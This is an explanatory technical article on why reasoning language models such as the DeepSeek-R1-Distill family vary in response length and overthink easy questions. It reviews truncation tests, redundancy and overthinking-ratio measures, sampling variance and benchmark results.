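# Overthinking in reasoning language models: why response lengths vary and what that means for shortening them

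## Reasoning models, distillation and the length of a response

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. OpenAI popularized the idea with o1 in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with DeepSeek-R1 and published both the model and its training recipe. Raschka (2026) observes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that such models are now a standard part of new releases. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family of July 2026 comes in three sizes, each with five or six settings for how much the model reasons.

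A reasoning trace is the text of a model's intermediate steps. DeepSeek-R1 puts its trace between a pair of tags and then gives the user an answer. In a typical trace, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result and often writes "wait" and starts over. These steps raise accuracy on hard problems, but models also spend tokens that do not improve the answer, which researchers call overthinking. It is common on easy questions. The same model can also write a response several times longer on one run than on another, even when the question is the same. If a model already produces short correct answers some of the time, its developers might be able to make it do so most of the time. How much they can shorten responses depends on how much lengths vary, and why.

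### Tokens and what they cost

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. Response length is the number of tokens in one complete output, including the trace. A model produces tokens one at a time, each with its own pass through the network, so a response of 10,000 tokens needs about ten times as many passes as one of 1,000. The server also keeps data in memory for every token so far, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a long response takes up memory that could have served other users. Commercial providers usually charge by the token, so longer responses also cost more.

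DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024 and spent an average of 8,793 tokens on reasoning per problem, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025). GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning trace, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Longer responses are not always more accurate, however. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison on a 2025 mathematics contest in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly five times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for similar accuracy. The paper also points out that a developer pays for training once, whereas the cost of long answers recurs with every use.

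DeepSeek-R1 writes longer responses to harder questions. It uses fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 for the simpler competition problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. Even so, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists excessive reasoning on simpler questions among the model's limitations.

### Distillation

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and few people can run a model that large. Distillation is a way to pass its ability to a smaller model. The large model, called the teacher, writes responses to many questions, and developers then train the smaller model, called the student, to reproduce them.

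The training step is supervised fine-tuning. The student receives a question *x* and the teacher's response up to some point, and training raises the probability that it assigns to the teacher's next token. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, write the quantity to minimize, for a response of *N* tokens, as

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Every token has the same weight in this sum. A redundant fourth check of a result counts as much as the step that solved the problem. The marker that closes the trace is one more token to predict, so the student also learns from the teacher when to stop.

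The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are the best-known product of this method and the main models tested in research on response length. DeepSeek built a training set of about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 are reasoning problems with traces from an intermediate version of R1, and the rest cover tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, but does not report selecting for short responses. The mathematics examples average 6,094 tokens and the programming examples 7,436. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing open models on this set, four from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from Meta's Llama series, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It left reinforcement learning on these models to others, so later researchers who shorten the models' answers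 start from models trained only on examples.

Student models learn a teacher's style along with its skill. Yu and colleagues had a model write 48,000 solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems, of which 22,222 had the right final answer and 25,778 a wrong one, and fine-tuned separate students on each set. Students trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the right ones on mathematics benchmarks. This suggests that much of what a student learns is how to work through a problem, by breaking it down and carrying a derivation through many steps. The result doesn't show that correctness is worthless, since a solution with a wrong final answer may still be sound for most of its length.

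Distilled students also pick up the length of their teachers' responses. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) blended the weights of a reasoning model with those of a short-answer model in varying proportions and used each blend to teach students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Two of their three reasoning models came from the R1-Distill family. When the teachers' solutions were shorter and contained fewer "wait"s, the students' solutions were too. On simple word problems, students of the pure reasoning teachers averaged 3,596 tokens, and students of the pure short-answer teachers averaged 411. The students of the reasoning teachers even exceeded the length of their training examples. They had trained on solutions averaging 2,100 to 3,100 tokens but wrote 2,800 to 7,000 on a mathematics benchmark, and between 14% and 80% of their responses fell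 into loops. These students are smaller than any R1-Distill model, and Kim and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, so the excess may be milder elsewhere. However, *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes a similar failure in other small distilled models, which sometimes repeated themselves and reflected for so long that they gave no final answer.

### Why one question yields many lengths

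At each position a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In random sampling, the software draws the next token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the network gives token *i* a score $z_i$, then at temperature *T* its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

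*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a point in one response where the model assigned 49.75% probability to "know", 43.91% to "have" and 3.18% to "need". Lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes these figures to about 55%, 44% and 0.6%, which nearly eliminates "need" but still leaves "know" and "have" close. The sampled token then influences every later token. A trace of several thousand tokens contains many such close choices, and one option may lead straight to the answer while another leads to a failed attempt and two rounds of checking.

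Greedy decoding often fails to remove the variation in practice, although in theory it should. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on twelve hardware configurations, which differed in the type and number of processors and in how many questions they handled at once. Such differences can change the order in which numbers are added, which affects rounding enough to flip a near-tie between two tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a hard mathematics contest, the lengths of responses to the same question had an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens in a common 16-bit number format. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size without a reasoning trace, the figure was 211. Part of that gap comes from the token limits, which were 32,768 for the reasoning model and 2,048 for the other. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on this contest disappeared for both models.

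Sampling remains the normal way to use and test reasoning models. The DeepSeek-AI Team found that greedy decoding led to more repetition in long outputs, and evaluated its models by sampling 4 to 64 responses per question at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The top-p setting limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The reported accuracy, pass@1, is the average over all responses.

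### Measuring the spread

Suppose a model answers one question five times, always correctly, with responses of 900, 1,100, 2,000, 2,300 and 3,700 tokens. The mean is 2,000. The differences from the mean are −1,100, −900, 0, 300 and 1,700, and their squares average 1,000,000, so the standard deviation is 1,000 tokens. This is the within-question spread: how much length varies when one model answers the same question repeatedly. (Some researchers divide the sum of squares by four instead of five, which gives 1,118.)

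The between-question spread is how much a model's average length differs from one question to another. A model that averages 400 tokens on a sum, 2,000 on the question above and 8,000 on a contest problem has a wide between-question spread. Much of it may be justified, since harder problems take more work, but difficulty cannot explain why the same question took 900 tokens once and 3,700 another time.

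Standard deviations tend to grow with response length, which makes them hard to compare. The coefficient of variation solves this by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. In the example, it is 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5. If the responses to the contest problem had a standard deviation of 2,000 around their mean of 8,000, their coefficient would be 0.25, so they would vary more in tokens but less relative to their mean.

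### Training on pairs and groups of responses

Because a model gives many responses to one question, developers can train it on the differences among them. Preference training on pairs uses two responses to the same question, one of them labeled as preferred. Direct preference optimization, the common form that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. What the model learns depends on how the pairs are chosen. If the preferred response is always the shorter of two correct ones, the model learns to give shorter responses. By contrast, when DeepSeek-AI used 66,000 pairs to train a separate model that scores helpfulness, it kept the preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths overall so that length would not influence the scores.

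Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own responses and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. DeepSeek used it for R1. For each question the model samples a group of *G* responses, 16 in R1's case, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

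$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and limits how much the model can change in one step.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and half the group is correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, the wrong one gets −3.87 and each correct one +0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation thus magnifies rare outcomes, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts among the method's biases. If all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The model can learn from such questions again once a developer adds a length penalty, which gives equally correct responses different rewards.

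DeepSeek applied no such penalty to R1-Zero, a predecessor of R1 that it trained by reinforcement learning alone. The reward depended only on the correctness of the answer and its format. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the average response grew steadily longer.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may also have opposite effects on the variety of a model's responses. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which supervised fine-tuning widened the range of solution paths and reinforcement learning narrowed it. If so, the R1-Distill models' responses to the same question should vary widely, because these models went through only supervised fine-tuning.

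### The recurring benchmarks

Five sets of test questions appear often in this research. GSM8K is the easiest and consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, graded from level 1 to level 5. The AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder competition for strong high-school students. It has two exams a year with 15 problems each, so one problem in a full year's set is worth 3.3 percentage points, and small differences in accuracy mean little.

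The other two benchmarks are outside mathematics. GPQA consists of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and most researchers use its "Diamond" subset. LiveCodeBench uses programming-contest problems and runs the model's code against hidden tests. Its problems vary widely in difficulty. R1 solved all of those labelled easy and 34% of those labelled hard.

DeepSeek published scores for R1 and its six students on all of these except GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

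| Model | Starting model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 93.9 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
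| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 94.5 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled models with at least 7 billion parameters differ by only a few points on MATH-500, but their AIME scores range from 50% to 73%. A method that shortens answers can therefore have little effect on MATH-500 accuracy and still lower AIME accuracy substantially.

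Difficulty labels reflect human judgement and do not always match how hard a problem is for a model. The DeepSeek-AI Team noticed that R1-Zero at times scored slightly higher on MATH problems of levels 3 and 4 than on those of level 1, partly because level 1 has only 43 problems and the model repeatedly failed a few in geometry. For studying response length, it makes more sense to call a question easy if the model answers it correctly in all or nearly all of its samples.

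## Tests of how much reasoning an easy question needs

A model may answer a question correctly in every sample and still need most of its reasoning trace to do so, so length alone cannot show overthinking. Researchers have to identify which part of a response was unnecessary for reaching the correct answer. They have tried to do this by finding where the correct answer first appears, cutting traces short, and having the model answer without a trace.

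### Solutions after the first correct one

The best-known early example comes from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024). In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, they asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, what 2 plus 3 is. The response was 901 tokens long and contained 13 solutions (stretches of text that each state an answer). The first solution reached 5 within 39 tokens. In later solutions, the model counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

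Chen and colleagues turned this observation into a measure, outcome efficiency. For a test set of *N* questions it is

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\left(c_1\,\frac{f_1}{t_1} + c_2\,\frac{f_2}{t_2} + \dots + c_N\,\frac{f_N}{t_N}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the number of tokens in the response to question *i* and $f_i$ is the number up to the first correct answer. The factor $c_i$ is 1 if the response contains a correct solution and 0 if it does not. For 2 plus 3, the efficiency is 39 / 901, or 4.3%.

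That example is extreme. On three sets of mathematics problems, from elementary-school arithmetic to MATH-500, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 had efficiencies between 42% and 52%. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct, and it usually took up less than 60% of the tokens. On the elementary-school problems, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, 38.7% of the response.

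QwQ and R1 gave more solutions per response when the problem was easier. On levels 1 and 2 of MATH-500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions and R1 averaged 4.6, compared with 3.0 and 3.9 on levels 4 and 5. Total length still rose with difficulty because each solution to a hard problem is longer. Repetition therefore accounts for much of the length of a response to an easy problem.

Efficiency scores should be read alongside accuracy, because a wrong response scores zero and a model that writes only one solution has an efficiency equal to its accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which writes no reasoning trace, solved 75.4% of MATH-500 and so had an efficiency of 75.4%. R1 solved 96.4% but had an efficiency of 51.0%. The measure also starts counting waste only when the model writes down an answer, although the model may have been able to answer earlier.

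### Cutting a trace short

A truncation test measures how much of a reasoning trace the model needed to answer a question. The researcher lets the model write a full trace, divides it into steps and keeps only the first few. The researcher then inserts the marker that closes a trace, has the model give its answer, and repeats this at successive cuts. Because the text before each cut stays fixed, the test compares different amounts of the same reasoning.

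Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, define redundancy as the share of steps that come after the earliest cut with a correct answer. If a trace has *N* steps and the model first answers correctly after *k* of them, its redundancy is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

Redundancy is the percentage of a trace's steps that were not needed, so a trace of 20 steps that needed only 4 has a redundancy of 80%. The researchers sampled three responses from each of four models to 60 GSM8K problems and 150 MATH-500 problems, and measured only the 1,880 correct responses out of 2,520. They began a new step at paragraph breaks and at words such as "wait" and "therefore". When they forced a model to answer from a shortened trace, they limited the answer to 64 tokens, which left almost no room for further reasoning. They then repeated the test by giving the question and the shortened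 trace to another model, GPT-4o mini. The table gives average redundancy in percent.

| Model | GSM8K, model itself | GSM8K, outside reader | MATH-500, model itself | MATH-500, outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8 | 58.1 | 69.0 | 58.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5 | 59.7 | 91.0 | 60.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5 | 34.1 | 61.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6 | 33.5 | 90.9 | 31.0 |

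In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median response needed only its first step. To find where the logarithm of *x*² is defined, R1 needed only its first step but wrote 85 more, in which it derived the result again in other ways and considered which base the logarithm had. On a base-conversion problem, R1 needed all 45 of its steps.

Redundancy fell as problems got harder in all four models, most steeply in the distilled one, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where it went from 73.1% on level 1 of MATH-500 to 46.1% on level 5. The number of steps this model needed rose from 4.5 to 32.3. Its true redundancy may be lower, because Zhai and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens, which may have excluded some of the problems on which it needs a long trace. Only 261 of its 450 MATH-500 responses were measured, whereas DeepSeek reports an accuracy of 92.8% on the full benchmark.

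They also deleted single steps from the middle of traces. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, deleting a step changed the answer 0.5% of the time on MATH-500 and 4.4% of the time on GSM8K. Deleting many steps at once could change the answer more often. If two steps contain the same result, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both might change it.

### Accuracy along the trace

A single forced answer can be right by luck. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced this problem by sampling 16 answers at every cut. They call the procedure step-wise truncation probing. Cuts fall about every 256 tokens, starting with an empty trace. Let *L*(*k*) be the number of tokens in the first *k* steps, *P*(*k*) the share of the 16 answers that are correct at that point, and *n* the number of steps in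 the whole trace. The reference point *k*\* is the earliest cut at which *P*(*k*) reaches its highest value. The overthinking ratio and the accuracy degradation are then

$$\mathrm{OR} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \mathrm{AD} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

Suppose a trace has eight steps of 256 tokens each. With no reasoning, 8 of 16 answers are correct. This rises to 12 after one step and 16 after two, then falls to 15 by the end. Accuracy peaks after 512 of the 2,048 tokens, so the overthinking ratio is 75%. The degradation is one answer in 16, or 6.25 percentage points.

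Guan and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question from each of six models on 963 questions. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 points below the peak. The table gives the overthinking ratio in percent, then the degradation in points, for five of the models. AIME here combines the 2024, 2025 and 2026 contests.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
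|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.4 / 2.8 | 62.9 / 9.8 | 58.8 / 25.6 | 62.8 / 15.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.3 / 1.8 | 59.0 / 7.5 | 65.2 / 18.7 | 55.9 / 10.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 84.6 / 1.8 | 59.9 / 5.0 | 63.6 / 16.4 | 66.2 / 12.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 92.0 / 1.7 | 63.5 / 1.5 | 73.9 / 10.7 | 68.2 / 8.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.4 / 1.7 | 34.4 / 3.0 | 35.4 / 16.2 | 49.1 / 9.9 |

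MATH-500 is the easiest of the four benchmarks for the six models. Averaged over those models, it has the highest ratio, at 78.8%, and the smallest loss, at 1.8 points. The later part of a trace there wastes tokens but seldom turns a right answer into a wrong one. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, most late steps leave accuracy unchanged. The ratio varies a good deal among newer models. On MATH-500, Qwen3-30B has a higher ratio than any of the distilled models, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has about half theirs. GPT-OSS-20B also averages only 1,400 reasoning tokens on this benchmark, against 3,652 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and is slightly more accurate.

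The ratio does not directly show how many tokens could be saved, because it leaves out the tokens in the forced answers. The model can use up to 4,096 tokens for each forced answer and is prompted to reason step by step, so without its full trace it can do some of the reasoning in the answer. With no trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still solved 81.6% of MATH-500, compared with 93.1% after full reasoning.

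Testing with an empty trace also helps explain why Zhai and colleagues found high redundancy for Qwen3 when the model answered for itself and much less when an outside reader answered. They suggest that the model reads its own style of reasoning especially well. But Guan and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B solved 59% of MATH-500 without any trace, so in many cases the first step may have been enough because the model could answer without it.

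Another problem with the ratio is that it can count failed attempts on hard benchmarks as overthinking. If a model never gets a question right, its accuracy is zero wherever the trace is cut, so the earliest peak is at the empty trace and the whole trace counts as overthinking. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 48% of the AIME questions correctly, so its ratio there probably includes many failed attempts as well as unnecessary checks.

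The degradation figure is too high because picking the best of many noisy measurements favors lucky ones. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% at each of ten cuts. The chance of 16 correct answers out of 16 at a given cut is 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%, so the chance of at least one perfect score across the ten cuts is 87%. The measured peak would average about 99%, and the degradation about 9 points, even though true accuracy never fell. When Guan and colleagues used only 4 of their 16 answers per cut, the average degradation rose from 9.03 to 11.07 points and the overthinking ratio from 64.3% to 74.7%. Both figures would probably fall with more than 16 answers per cut. The small losses measured on MATH-500 are therefore overestimates, and part of the larger losses elsewhere may be noise.

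### Reasoning past a correct answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish two outcomes when a model keeps reasoning after it could have answered correctly. In verbose overthinking the final answer stays right, and in harmful overthinking it becomes wrong. To test for these, they cut traces at every line break and add the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" to prompt an answer. The harmful rate is the share of all responses that are correct at some cut but wrong at the end.

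Most of their tests used models that also read images, but they tested two models on text alone. On GPQA, the harmful rate was 22.1% for Qwen3 and 20.3% for InternS1, a scientific model. On AIME 2025, it was 33.3% for both. If Qwen3 had always stopped at the first correct cut, its AIME accuracy would have been 91.7% instead of 58.3%.

Luck may account for part of this difference too. A trace with hundreds of cuts gives the model hundreds of chances to give the right answer at least once. If a model guessed independently among four options at ten cuts, it would be right at least once in 94% of traces. Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 cuts, and only 77.9% of them gave the correct answer at any cut, so its forced answers were not independent guesses. But chance could still have played some part whenever the model changed its answer. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should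 matter most in multiple-choice questions, whereas in their tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common in free-form questions (24%) than in multiple-choice ones (11%).

Guan and colleagues found much smaller losses on AIME than Caldarella and colleagues did, of 1.5 and 2.5 points for two Qwen3 models. These models were different versions and more accurate to begin with, but the two groups also measured losses differently. If one forced answer in 16 is correct at some cut and none is at the end, Guan and colleagues record a degradation of 6.25 points, while Caldarella and colleagues count the whole response as harmful because of a single lucky answer. The smaller figures are therefore the better guide to how often a model loses an answer it had securely reached.

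### Repeated runs of the same question

Zhai and colleagues and Guan and colleagues both measured how much the wasted share varies when a model answers the same question again. Zhai and colleagues call the variation small. Among problems with at least two correct responses, redundancy had an average standard deviation of 2.6 points for QwQ-32B, 4.1 for Qwen3-30B, 8.9 for DeepSeek-R1 and 11.1 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Guan and colleagues found variation they call substantial, with two traces from the same model on the same question differing by an average of 20.2 points in overthinking ratio and 10.1 points in degradation.

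For the distilled model, the results agree more closely than the descriptions do. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's most and least redundant responses to the same problem differed by 24.5 points on average. With two responses per problem, this is the average difference between them. With three, the average difference between pairs is two thirds as large. Two responses to the same problem therefore differed by 16 to 24.5 points on average, a range that includes Guan and colleagues' figure.

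Some of this variation comes from the test. When Guan and colleagues dropped 4 of the 16 answers at each cut, the peak stayed in the same place only 85% of the time, and a shifted peak changes the ratio. But QwQ and Qwen3 varied much less than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under the same procedure, so noise in the test is unlikely to explain all of the variation. The distilled model seems to waste a large part of its trace on some runs and much less on others, even when it answers correctly each time.

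### Turning the trace off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, which allows a simpler test. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) compared the two modes in eight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. They chose questions that a bright middle-school student could handle, from six domains. Three of the domains depend on finding or recalling facts, and the other three on simple reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent for a small and a large model, and the average length of the large model's responses in words. In each pair of values, the one without a trace comes first.

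| Domain | Accuracy, 0.6B | Accuracy, 32B | Words, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 43.6 → 41.7 | 74.8 → 70.2 | 21 → 222 |
| Finding a fact in a long text | 77.6 → 80.4 | 98.3 → 98.0 | 15 → 255 |
| Recalling facts | 1.5 → 1.5 | 8.8 → 7.3 | 48 → 976 |
| First-grade arithmetic | 87.7 → 97.4 | 94.9 → 100 | 42 → 290 |
| Date arithmetic | 5.0 → 35.4 | 100 → 100 | 63 → 1,004 |
| Easy logic puzzles | 26.7 → 75.0 | 87.5 → 99.6 | 376 → 686 |

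In the factual domains, reasoning helped little or not at all at either model size. A model can't derive a fact it doesn't know, yet the 32B model wrote 20 times as many words when it tried to recall one. In the reasoning domains, reasoning helped the small model a lot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit on simple reasoning mostly disappears above 4 to 8 billion parameters.

That conclusion fits date arithmetic but not all of their results. On logic puzzles, the 32B model still gained 12 points while writing less than twice as many words. On GSM8K, which they tested separately, reasoning raised accuracy from 65.3% to 92.3% for the 32B model and from 74.8% to 91.5% for the 235B model. The scores without a trace look low, however. In Chen and colleagues' tests, two models of about 70 billion parameters that write no trace solved 92.6% and 95.8% of GSM8K with 220 to 317 tokens. With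 the trace off, the Qwen3 models wrote about 118 words per answer, which may have been too few. If so, many of these problems need a few written steps, but not the 764 words that the 32B model used with its trace on.

A question that is easy to state may be hard to work out. Zhang and colleagues tested harder versions of the date questions, such as which date falls 3,674 days after February 26, 1068. The 32B model answered 17.6% of these correctly without a reasoning trace and 82.7% with one, so most of its accuracy depended on the traces, which averaged about 3,700 words.

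The R1-Distill models have no official switch for turning reasoning off, so Zhang and colleagues tested them only with reasoning on. On first-grade arithmetic, the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen-based versions reasoned for about 60 words. On GSM8K they used about 100 words, compared with 623 for Qwen3-32B, and were less accurate, at 72.3%, 83.0% and 88.0%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 3.3% of the questions that count in days, and the researchers left it out of a later analysis because it didn't reason at length. These models can write several thousand tokens on MATH-500, but there may be little to remove from their reasoning on the simplest arithmetic.

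### The value of a check and the use of hindsight

All the ratios so far count a check as waste if the answer was already right. But the model writes the check before anyone has graded its answer, and a check can be worthwhile even if it usually changes nothing. Suppose a model's first solution is correct 95% of the time, and a second look takes 300 tokens and corrects half of the errors. Accuracy rises to 97.5%. The ratios would count those 300 tokens as overthinking in 95% of responses, but the model has to generate them every time to correct the errors it does, which works out to 12,000 tokens per corrected error. Whether that is too many depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

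Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with such rare corrections. The first solution was correct in just over 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, so a later solution supplied it in up to 8%. When they trained QwQ to stop after its first correct solution, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.0% to 91.0%, and keeping one more solution raised it to 92.8%. But they found that the second solution often repeated the method of the first, which makes it a less useful check because it can repeat the same mistake.

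Zhang and colleagues measured when further checks stop improving accuracy. They used another model to divide traces into complete attempts at an answer, then cut each trace after a fixed number of attempts. On the questions that count in days, Qwen3-32B reached 84.8% after eight attempts, 85.1% after nine and 83.8% with its full trace. In this model and in R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the later attempts mostly confirmed an answer the model had already reached. Qwen3-235B kept trying alternatives instead, and its accuracy fell from 63.3% after eight attempts to 52.9% at the end. The researchers chose eight after seeing these results, but they applied the same cut-off to every question, which makes the result stronger evidence of waste than one based on a separate cut-off for each trace.

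The truncation ratios rely on such separate cut-offs, and finding them requires the correct answer. Using the correct answers, Guan and colleagues could match the accuracy of full reasoning with 14.2% of the reasoning tokens if they chose a stopping point for each trace. They needed 35.0% if all traces for a question shared one token limit, because traces for the same question reach the answer at different points. The correct answer isn't available when a model is in use, and simple signals for when to stop can be misleading. Zhai and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number. This removed 68% of the words, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because R1 often restates an intermediate result before it does the final calculation.

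## Measured response lengths across domains, model sizes and repeated runs

Only the variation in length across a model's repeated answers to the same question shows that it can already answer that question more briefly. Many surveys report a single figure that also includes variation between questions, so it helps to separate the two before looking at the results.

### Separating the two spreads

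Pooling responses to different questions can make a model look erratic even when its response lengths vary much less on each question. For example, a model might answer two questions many times each, averaging 1,000 tokens on the first and 9,000 on the second, with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean on each (200 and 1,800 tokens). The pooled responses would have a mean of 5,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 4,200, which gives a coefficient of variation of 84%.

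The law of total variance splits the variance of the length *L* into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(L) = \operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(L \mid q)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[L \mid q]\big)$$

The first part is the average variance within a question *q*, and the second is the variance of the questions' means. In the example, the first part is (200² + 1,800²) / 2 = 1,640,000. Both means lie 4,000 tokens from the overall mean, so the second part is 4,000² = 16,000,000. Only 9.3% of the total variance lies within questions.

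Two questions that each average 5,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 4,200 would give the same pooled figure of 84%, but all of the variance would lie within questions. Only repeated runs can distinguish the two cases, because with one response per question, a difference in length could come from the question or from random variation between runs. With a few responses per question, the averages still differ partly by chance, which makes the between-question variance look too large.

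Shares of variance also give long responses more weight. In the example, the 9,000-token question accounts for 99% of the within-question variance. Responses to easy questions are usually short, so each question's coefficient of variation measures their variability better than a share of the total variance does.

### Repeated runs of the same question

Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025), in *CASTILLO*, measured how much response length varies when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. They ran 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on about 11,000 prompts and collected ten responses from each model to each prompt. Three of their seven datasets contain general requests and conversations, and four contain programming tasks. They calculated the coefficient of variation in length for each prompt, then averaged it for each combination of model and dataset. These averages range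 from 7% to 45%, and high values are especially common on the programming tasks. They tested ordinary instruction-tuned models and left reasoning models to future work.

*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how response lengths vary on GSM8K, an easy dataset. It uses 16 responses to each training question and divides the length of each correct response by the average for its question, to remove differences between questions. Many of the correct responses were well below their question's average. Even DeepSeekMath-7B, an older mathematics model that used the fewest tokens of the models tested, gave 8.37% of its correct responses in less than half its average length for the question.

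The best-known figures for reasoning models come from *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight commercial models on nine datasets to find out what the models actually cost to use. They then ran three of the models five more times on each of 60 AIME questions, for a total of six runs per question. The table shows how much the number of reasoning tokens varied.

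| Model | Average coefficient of variation | Largest ratio of longest to shortest run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.38 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.13 | 2.0 |

The 9.7-fold difference is the largest among 180 combinations of model and question. On average, the longest of the six runs used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The paper gives an overall coefficient of 0.29, although the three averages in the table have a mean of 0.25. The repeat runs took place on different days from the original ones, so changes by the providers may have added to the variation. The three models also had different settings, with GPT-5.2 reasoning at high effort and GPT-5 Mini at medium.

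In relative terms, these reasoning models varied no more than ordinary ones, since all three averages fall within CASTILLO's range. Their responses vary by far more tokens because they are longer. The typical standard deviation in CASTILLO is a few dozen to a few hundred tokens, whereas a spread of 24% around 7,000 tokens is almost 1,700. This variation also affects comparisons between models. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) describes repeated tests of 12 reasoning models. The results of 30 runs overlapped so much that comparing two models on a single run each could reverse their ranking.

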